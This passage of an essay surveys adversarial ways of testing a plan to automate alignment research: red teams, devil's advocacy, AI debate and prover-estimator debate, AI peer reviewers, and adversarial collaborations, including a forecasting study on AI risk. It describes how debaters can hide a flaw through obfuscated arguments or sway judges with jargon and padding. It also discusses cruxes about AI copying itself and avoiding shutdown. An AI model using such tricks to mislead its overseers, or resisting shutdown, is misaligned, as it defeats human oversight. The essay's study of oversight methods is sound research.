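| Method | Who attacks | What they have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | A separate group | Flaws, often found by trying to break the system |
| Devil's advocate | One member of the group | Arguments against the plan, whatever she believes |
| Dialectical inquiry | Supporters of a rival plan | The rival plan and the case for it |
| Debate before a judge | Two opposed sides | Arguments that persuade the judge |

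A red team can produce evidence as well as arguments. To test the plan to automate alignment research, a red team might slip a subtly falsified paper into the agents' work and see whether the human reviewers approve it. If they do, the red team has a concrete example to support O1 (people cannot judge the research well enough).

According to the management researcher Richard Cosier, dialectical inquiry differs from devil's advocacy mainly in requiring an alternative. A devil's advocate can attack automated alignment research without suggesting anything else, but dialectical inquiry would also require somebody to defend a rival plan, such as slowing AI development until human researchers catch up. More objections might not change the mind of someone like Carlsmith, who supports automated alignment research partly for lack of a better plan, but a good rival plan could.

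### Whether assigned criticism improves decisions

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or an ordinary search for consensus. Both kinds of assigned conflict led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to work together again. Assigning the criticism may therefore protect the critic without making the experience pleasant for the group.

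Later work did not confirm that dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. The groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. The choice of task may explain some of the conflicting results. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) had already raised this concern about earlier studies, many of which used the artificial exercise of learning to predict a number from several unreliable cues.

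The evidence that assigned criticism beats no criticism is more consistent. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who had heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both techniques had outperformed expert advice that nobody was assigned to challenge. An organiser should therefore worry more about having a formal critic than about which of the two methods to use.

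These results apply best to flaws that an intelligent outsider could find by questioning assumptions. A devil's advocate can't object that a sabotage test was in the model's training data if she doesn't know it was there.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a critic's sincerity matters. In one experiment, each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. She believed she was exchanging arguments with three other people, but the experimenters had written all their messages in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the award should be low. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

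According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants believed about the speaker. Those who faced the devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held.

In another experiment, published in 2001, Nemeth's team measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed. The researchers compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of a devil's advocate. The group knew that the first privately agreed with the position she was arguing, knew that the second disagreed with it, and did not know what the third thought. The sincere dissenter produced better results than all three.

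Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*) that people think harder when they face someone who sincerely disagrees with them, and that they can't properly argue with someone who is pretending to disagree. She also said that one challenger weakens the majority's influence even if the challenger is wrong.

Some writers, such as Varol (2018), conclude that devil's advocates don't work. Varol says that groups with an appointed devil's advocate show little more original thinking than groups with no dissenter. This conflicts less with Schwenk's finding than it seems to, because Nemeth was interested in how widely people think, while the earlier experiments mostly scored their judgments and assumptions. Reviewers of a safety proposal mainly need correct objections, and a fatal flaw matters just as much if the person who found it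 was playing a role. The danger is that colleagues won't check an objection they think the devil's advocate doesn't believe.

A real critic, when one is available, is better than a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study in which teams made better decisions when members disagreed before the discussion. Automated alignment research has plenty of sincere opponents, including Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares, so a laboratory has little reason to ask a supporter to imitate them. A devil's advocate is more useful for a new or confidential plan that everyone in the room likes.

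### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems could debate each other to help people judge work they don't fully understand. Two systems defend opposite answers, a person or weaker AI decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The proposal relies on flaws being easier to expose than to hide. If they are, honesty should be the winning strategy, because the opponent of a false answer needs to expose only one flaw in the argument for it.

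Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate this with a large piece of software.

1. One AI writes the code, and a second AI claims that a particular function gives the wrong result for a certain input.
2. The first AI traces the calculation step by step to show that the result is right.
3. The second AI replies that one step relies on a software library that doesn't behave as the first AI assumes.
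4. The first AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The second AI answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use.

The judge now only has to check the version number, without understanding the rest of the code. If alignment research could be broken down in the same way, debate would partly answer O1. It would answer O2 less well, because two debaters that share their training may also share a blind spot, and neither would point out a flaw that falls within it.

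### Obfuscated arguments

Debate can fail even when the honest side knows that the conclusion is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater presents a case with 1,000 difficult steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which one. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, that step will almost certainly be correct, and the judge will think the challenge was baseless. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it arose in debate experiments.

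Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this problem by changing what each side has to do. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only gives each one a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether that probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim alone.

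In the example with 1,000 steps, Bob could give every step a 99.9% probability of being correct, which implies about one mistake in total. Alice doesn't know where the mistake is either, so she can't show that any particular figure is clearly wrong, and Bob wins.

Bob could also use this answer to defeat an honest Alice whose 1,000 steps are all correct. She could prove that one step is certain, but that would correct Bob's figure by only a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Alice could make her case more stable by offering many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test.

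In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument can provably win. An honest estimator can also provably win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computing, whether or not the argument is stable. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones, which is sensible when a false one could lead a laboratory to trust a dangerous system. But the proofs apply only to problems that can be divided into parts a person can judge, and nobody has shown that the conceptual side of alignment research can be divided this way.

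The main theorem in an early version of this work was wrong because of how the paper had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now among its authors, found the error and fixed it with a new definition, without abandoning the original idea.

### What the judge could see

In the best-known early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered much more accurately after a debate. Another 2024 team, led by Kenton, let some judges see everything the debaters saw, and debate then did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in Khan's experiment probably came from the debaters quoting useful passages, rather than from the judge getting better at spotting bad arguments.

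*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 and gave the AI debaters reference sources to quote from. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave the debaters no extra documents and relied on a capable model knowing more than ordinary people about ten unfamiliar technologies. The table shows how often human judges were right.

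| Experiment | What only the debaters had | Before or without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | 63% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | No extra documents, but more knowledge | 41% | 58% |

In the two later experiments, hearing from only one AI adviser, which was assigned the right or the wrong answer about equally often, did not improve accuracy. Accuracy fell from 61% to 60% in the first and from 51% to 49% in the second. Hearing both sides therefore seems to matter.

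The 58% accuracy is less impressive than the rise from 41% suggests, because guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small to show that 58% is better than guessing. The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make the judges reliable.

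Letting judges talk to one another after a debate did not improve their accuracy further (63% before and 62% after). The problem was worse for AI panels made up of seven copies of one model, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A laboratory that uses AI judges should therefore mix models, for much the same reason it should mix reviewers.

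Reviewers of a new proposal can usually read the whole document, so the most relevant tests let the judge see everything. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran such a test with programming problems and logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed.

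Debate led judges to accept bad answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often in three of the five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. The three successful pairings differed from the other two in that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and nobody knows whether the same conditions would be enough for research proposals, which rarely have an answer that the judge can test.

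### How many real flaws AI critics find

Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This makes it attractive to use a much simpler procedure in which an AI writes one critique and a person reads it. The procedure's value depends on how many real flaws the critique identifies and how many false ones it reports.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then tested twelve AI reviewers. Their own system, which runs code and looks up cited papers, found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. The choice of model mattered most. With a one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small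 models that other researchers had trained for reviewing found less than 3%.

AI critics can also find errors that nobody planted. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Google's system on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs. The system found about 90% of the errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half when given a single request.

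These results are mostly about mistakes that are visible in the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. This gap is worrying for safety proposals because their worst flaw may be a missing test or an unstated assumption.

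Errors in reasoning can also be hard to detect. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports tests on 115 papers, each with one planted error that altered a finding, result or conclusion. The best system identified the error in only 27% of the papers, though it used a small model and a leading model might do much better. Sometimes the system recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review, so an organiser should ask to see the notes too.

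### How many false flaws they add

In the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues, most systems had a false-positive rate below 10% on papers without planted errors, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. These rates probably understate the nuisance to a human reader, because the researchers counted only clear claims of error and excluded debatable ones. *PRISM* (2026) reports that about 4% of one system's objections and 16% of another's were invented, and describes both figures as lower bounds.

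Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 82–86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst. Correct AI criticisms were more likely than the best human reviewer's to concern something significant. But the AI reviewers tended to exaggerate minor problems and misunderstand the conventions of specialised fields.

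Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% matched nothing a human reviewer had said, and 82% of those were correct. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism more often than pairs of human reviewers (21% compared with 3%). An objection raised by three AI reviewers therefore has less independent support than one raised by three people.

One of these AI reviewers was Claude Opus 4.5, and 84% of its criticisms were correct. In Drucker and Mahowald's definition game, however, people accepted only about a third of its counterexamples. The tasks were very different, and so were the requirements for raising objections. In the study of *Nature* papers, each AI reviewer could raise at most five points about a long paper with data and code. In the game, the model had to keep objecting to a single sentence, even after the obvious flaws were gone. An organiser who wants good objections should probably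 set a maximum number and no minimum.

### Whether people judge better with AI critiques

Evidence from programming is encouraging. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. However, people can often settle a dispute about a bug by running the code, and reviewers can't check an alignment strategy that way.

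A much larger trial says less than its size suggests. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the machine learning conference ICML to one of two policies. One banned AI models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But even the looser policy barred reviewers from asking an AI about a paper's strengths and weaknesses, so the trial did not test AI critiques. (In a later survey, 36.5% of the reviewers under that policy admitted to at least one forbidden use.)

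People may also need the help more than they realise. The same paper describes an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw the organisers had inserted.

### Weighing objections made to order

The partial-weight reading advises giving every objection some weight. This works badly when somebody has requested a set number of objections, because a red team will produce that many whether the plan is good or bad. Suppose a laboratory asks its red team for ten possible fatal flaws, and the director gives each an independent 5% chance of being real. The plan then has at most about a 60% chance of working (0.95¹⁰). If the laboratory had asked for forty flaws, the same rule would give the same plan at most about a 13% chance.

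Seeing which objections survive a reply is more informative. Suppose a correct objection survives the proposer's best answer 90% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. If an objection starts with a 5% chance of being correct, that chance rises to 19% if it survives and falls to 0.7% if it doesn't. The director can spend most of the available time on the surviving objections, starting with those that would most damage the proposal. The LMCA rubric's centrality mark is one way to rank them.

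A written reply to an objection isn't always necessary. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds of argument almost never changed the verdict, because the judges who benefited from the critic were already checking its claims. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that a rebuttal helped only after they deliberately weakened the judge. If a red team says that a sabotage test was in the training data, somebody should check the training records before anyone writes a rebuttal.

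Replies matter more when nobody can check the objection directly, as with O2's prediction that people will stop noticing the agents' shared errors as tasks get harder. But in these cases a judge must also rely almost entirely on the arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that tricks such as jargon and padding shifted human verdicts by about nine percentage points towards whichever side used them. An objection may therefore survive or fail because one side writes more persuasively. Asking both sides for short, plain statements should reduce this problem, although Kenton and colleagues warn that a strict word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

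A proposer might also answer a good objection with 200 pages of analysis that nobody has time to check. The organiser should treat that objection as still open, just as the estimator wins a prover-estimator debate when the prover can't show which probability is wrong. The critic should say which steps she doubts and how likely she thinks each is to be wrong, so that the proposer has something specific to answer, but she shouldn't have to find the mistake herself.

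## Adversarial collaboration and how often both sides are partly right

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree choose a test together before anyone knows whom the result will favour, whereas in a debate each side picks the evidence that helps it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as a better way to argue than the usual exchange of critiques and replies. The record of these collaborations is a direct test of the combination reading, since a joint study can show whether each side was right about a different part of the problem.

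### How the procedure works

Suppose a supporter and a critic of automated alignment research disagree about O2, the objection that errors in AI-made evidence are shared and go unnoticed. They could proceed as follows.

1. They agree on the claim in dispute. "Reviewers will miss shared errors" is too vague to test, so they might ask what share of 50 planted errors experienced reviewers will find in two days.
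2. Each writes down a prediction and says which results would change their mind. The critic expects reviewers to find less than 40% of the errors, and the supporter expects more than 70%.
3. A neutral arbiter whom both trust records the predictions, settles arguments about the design and keeps control of the data.
4. They publish the results together, whatever they are. If they still disagree about the meaning, each writes a separate discussion.

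Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman proposed rules much like these in 2001. They also advised both sides to accept in advance that the first study would be inconclusive and to let each side propose another experiment, because people who dislike a result often think of new objections to the test.

Agreeing on which claim to test can be the hardest step. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, classifies the speakers' premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. Disagreements over definitions need clearer wording. Experiments can test factual and causal premises, but they can't settle moral disagreements.

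The written predictions should also cover results in the middle. If the reviewers find 55% of the planted errors, the supporter and the critic can each claim to have been nearly right, unless they decided beforehand what they would conclude from such a figure.

Rivals can also differ in how confident they are in their predictions. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration between supporters of three theories of consciousness. One theory holds that what a person consciously sees can change only when the brain actively samples the scene, for example by moving the eyes or shifting attention. In the experiment, a target fades from awareness. Participants then either look towards it or keep their eyes still while the researchers move the image to reproduce the same visual input. Supporters of this theory confidently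 predict that the target will reappear sooner for people who move their eyes. Supporters of the other two theories predict the same result or no difference, but are less confident.

A test like this puts the confident theory at more risk than its rivals. Suppose one theory gives a result a 90% chance and another gives it 60%. The odds in favour of the confident theory rise by a factor of 1.5 if the result occurs and fall by a factor of four if it doesn't. Robinson and colleagues therefore plan several experiments, each of which mainly tests one theory, and advise against judging the outcome until all of them are complete. A second laboratory with no stake in the result will run the same experiment and analyse its data separately.

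### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising beyond that point. He had used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working adults at random moments how they felt. Average happiness rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, even among high earners.

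Killingsworth and Kahneman then re-examined Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the neutral party, and published the results in 2023. They found the levelling off only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth at each income, whose happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all after that. Among happier people, happiness kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The two patterns offset each other in the average, which is why Killingsworth had missed them.

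The collaborators could also explain Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 result. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people gave the happy answer. The questions could therefore separate unhappy people from the rest, but not fairly happy people from very happy ones. The 2010 conclusion would have been about right if it had been about unhappiness.

This case fits the combination reading almost perfectly, because each finding held for part of the population. The midpoint reading fits poorly, because a compromise between "levels off" and "keeps rising" would be that happiness rises half as fast above $100,000, which is wrong for the least happy people, the happier ones and the average.

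The reconciliation still left an assumption unexamined. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, praise the attempt but object to the conclusion that higher income reduces the suffering of unhappy people up to $100,000. The least happy people earning $60,000 are different people from the least happy people earning $200,000, so comparing the two groups does not show what would happen to an unhappy person who got a raise. Adversaries check each other's assumptions where they disagree, but have no particular reason to question an assumption they share. Two safety researchers who collaborate could miss a shared error just as easily.

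### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium tested two leading theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to highly interconnected activity, mainly towards the back of the brain. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan and was published before the results. Stanislas Dehaene, who developed the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, both co-wrote it.

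The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity with three techniques. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Both sides had agreed beforehand on what would count as a pass or a fail.

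Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report that some predictions of each theory succeeded, but other results challenged central claims of both. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when an image appeared but not when it disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment can't explain this, because other areas clearly responded to the disappearance. Areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised as predicted.

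The consortium did not declare a winner or treat either theory as refuted, and the dispute continued. Supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. After the first results came out in 2023, more than 100 researchers outside the consortium signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in mice and non-human primates.

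Both sides in Cogitate were partly right in that each made some correct predictions, but this is a much weaker result than the one on income. Nobody can combine those correct predictions into a single theory, and a third theory may explain the data better than either. Two experts with rival explanations of why a safety technique works could likewise both be wrong.

Mixed results are also likely whenever each side makes several predictions, even if one theory is much better. Suppose one theory's predictions come true 80% of the time and its rival's only 40%, and each side makes five independent predictions. There is a 61% chance that both theories will have at least one success and one failure. It would then be accurate to call both sides partly right, even though one theory is twice as reliable.

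### An argument about the word "and"

The 2001 collaboration between Hertwig and Kahneman, with Mellers as arbiter, was about the Linda experiment, in which most people judged that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig argued that this mistake goes away when people are asked about frequencies, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. He thought the remaining errors came from the word "and". In "we invited friends and colleagues", "and" covers everyone in either group, so some people might read "bank tellers and feminists" the same way.

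Hertwig suggested two clearer wordings, "bank tellers who are feminists" and "bank tellers and are feminists". Kahneman agreed that "who are" would eliminate the mistake, but expected the mistake to persist with "and are". Their disagreement was narrow and easy to test, and they had an arbiter. Even under these nearly ideal conditions, they drew different conclusions from the results and continued to disagree.

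Part of the reason may be that their wider dispute, about how badly people reason with probabilities, didn't depend on two phrases. The same could happen with a safety proposal. A critic who loses a bet about one test of human reviewers may still have five other reasons to think that reviewers can't judge alignment research. So before starting, the two sides should ask how much the result would change their overall estimates, as well as their opinions of the claim being tested.

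### What participants say

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted the participants in 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them took part. Asked whether they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 10 people (34%) said yes, 7 (24%) said no and 12 (41%) gave an answer too complicated to classify. Some of the complicated answers fit the idea that both sides were partly right. One participant said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

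Other answers suggest that participants judged their own side generously. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved by similar amounts or that their opponent had moved towards them. Five complained that their opponent had not moved enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side. If the results were as balanced as people often claimed, they would probably have gone against at least a few of the 29.

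The arbiters had less reason to favour either side, though Isch and colleagues heard from only three. The three described results in which both sides were "a bit right and a bit wrong in different contexts". One, who had arbitrated several projects, said that nobody had completely changed their mind, but that the evidence had not required them to, because both sides had usually been exaggerating.

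Some published adversarial collaborations have found that both sides were partly right. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) used two studies with a total of 6,181 people to test three rival ideas about whether people on the political right, people at both extremes or neither are especially slow to change their beliefs in response to evidence. An earlier version was subtitled "The Answer Depends on the Question".

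Nearly all the evidence comes from finished collaborations. Everyone who replied to Isch and colleagues had worked on a project that was published or close to completion. Isch and colleagues identified one collaboration whose members had given up on a joint paper, and there are probably others that outsiders haven't heard of. They also suspect that researchers who doubt their own theories avoid the method.

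If the losing side tends to drop out before publication, the combination reading could look much better supported than it is. Suppose people start 100 collaborations. In 50 of them both sides are partly right, and in the other 50 one side is simply wrong. If 80% of the first group are published but only 40% of the second, the published record will contain 40 collaborations in which both sides were partly right and 20 in which one side was wrong. Readers would conclude that both sides are partly right two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is half.

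The choice of adversaries probably has a similar effect. Most of these projects began with researchers who had each published evidence, so both sides had some support for their views. Some critics of a safety proposal have evidence of that kind, but others have only misread the proposal, as many of the researchers in *TASTE* had.

Even so, most participants thought the work was better than their other research, nobody thought it was worse, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Adversarial collaboration takes more effort than an ordinary project, mainly because people argue at length about the design. AI may help with that. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues have used it in a dispute about how strongly people notice members of minority groups (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*).

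### Twenty-two people and the risk from AI

None of the 17 projects that Isch and colleagues list by name is about AI. The closest example for AI safety is the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in that tournament argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments for AI risk, or that the two sides had not discussed them for long enough.

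*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the follow-up, for which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. (A version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.)

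The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

| Median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
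| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but the discussions caused little of the change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which coincided with the study. Only one clearly cited a better understanding of the evidence, in this case on how often other species died out after humans arrived.

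Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a final survey, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and people may be able to summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But more time and better explanations, the obvious remedies, had very little effect.

The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought that AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). They also gave fairly similar chances that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad within the next thousand years (40% and 30%). They disagreed mainly about timing, with the concerned group putting most of that risk before 2100 and the sceptics spreading it over the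 following centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

So the sceptics could be right about the pace of change and the concerned group about where it leads. In that case, the risk by 2100 would be close to the sceptics' estimate, but the risk over a thousand years would still be 30–40%. Taking the midpoint gives no clear answer, because the mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7%.

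Changing the definition of catastrophe did not close the gap. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

### What a crux is worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that would either happen or not happen by 2030. Everyone then estimated the chance of each of the most promising ones and said how it would change their estimate of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of a crux to one person as its value of information, which is the average change it would cause in that person's estimate, allowing for how likely each answer is:

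value = P(yes) × D(estimate if yes) + P(no) × D(estimate if no).

D is the distance of a new estimate, *a*, from the old one, *b*:

D = a × log(a / b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

The logarithms give more weight to a move from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 15.1%. This suits a group in which many people gave very small probabilities.

In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The value of this crux to her is about 0.0045 (using base-10 logarithms), which is about 2% of the 0.217 that learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth. That put it level with the concerned group's best questions.

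A good crux for one person may not bring two people closer to agreement, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much each question would reduce disagreement. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The table shows the answers of a typical pair with opposing views.

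| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Averaging Blake's and Yael's log odds gives a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, roughly one point smaller than now. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35% reduction because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Measured in percentage points, the gap shrinks by about 4.6%.

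Yael and Blake would move closer on this crux only if METR doesn't find the dangerous capabilities. If METR does find them, Yael becomes more worried and Blake hardly moves, so they disagree more than before. Yael doesn't expect her estimate to change on average, since 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is the 22.9% she started with. The expected gap still shrinks because Blake gives a lower probability than Yael to METR finding the capabilities, so averaging their probabilities puts more weight than hers alone on the outcome that would reassure her.

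Other questions would make the groups disagree more. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

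These effects are all small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that future evidence will raise their estimate to 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic can therefore expect the answer to any single question to shift their estimate only slightly on average.

### A crux that has resolved

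Most of the questions run until 2030, but the answer to one already seems clear. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Millennium Prize problem or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, appeared in November 2026. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces.

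The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% compared with 10%), and it probably happened four years early. But it was a poor crux, because neither group expected it to change their forecasts much. The median sceptic expected to give catastrophe a 0.12% chance if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 23.75%, so they expected to be slightly less worried if it did.

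They might not say so now, because they spent about ten minutes on this question and such quick answers were unreliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes considering how they would react to two increasingly deadly AI disasters by 2030, their median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below where they had started. Their individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Several had expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, but then lowered their estimates during the study because of growing attention from policymakers. Someone should ask the 22 participants for new estimates now, to show how well people can predict what will change their minds.

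### Why some disputes are easier to test

Killingsworth and Kahneman accepted the same dataset, but their claims implied different patterns in it. Once they looked at unhappy and happy people separately, anyone could check who was right about which group. The Cogitate researchers had to collect new data to test less precise theories, but they could still agree on what each theory predicted the brain recordings would show.

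The groups in the AI study disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants accepted theoretical arguments with several steps, for example that a capable AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off. The sceptics thought that such arguments usually fail in practice. They relied more on how quickly societies have changed in the past, which the concerned group considered a poor guide to something as new as AI. Sceptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants argued that many would have to go right for it to survive, much as reviewers of Carlsmith's report had.

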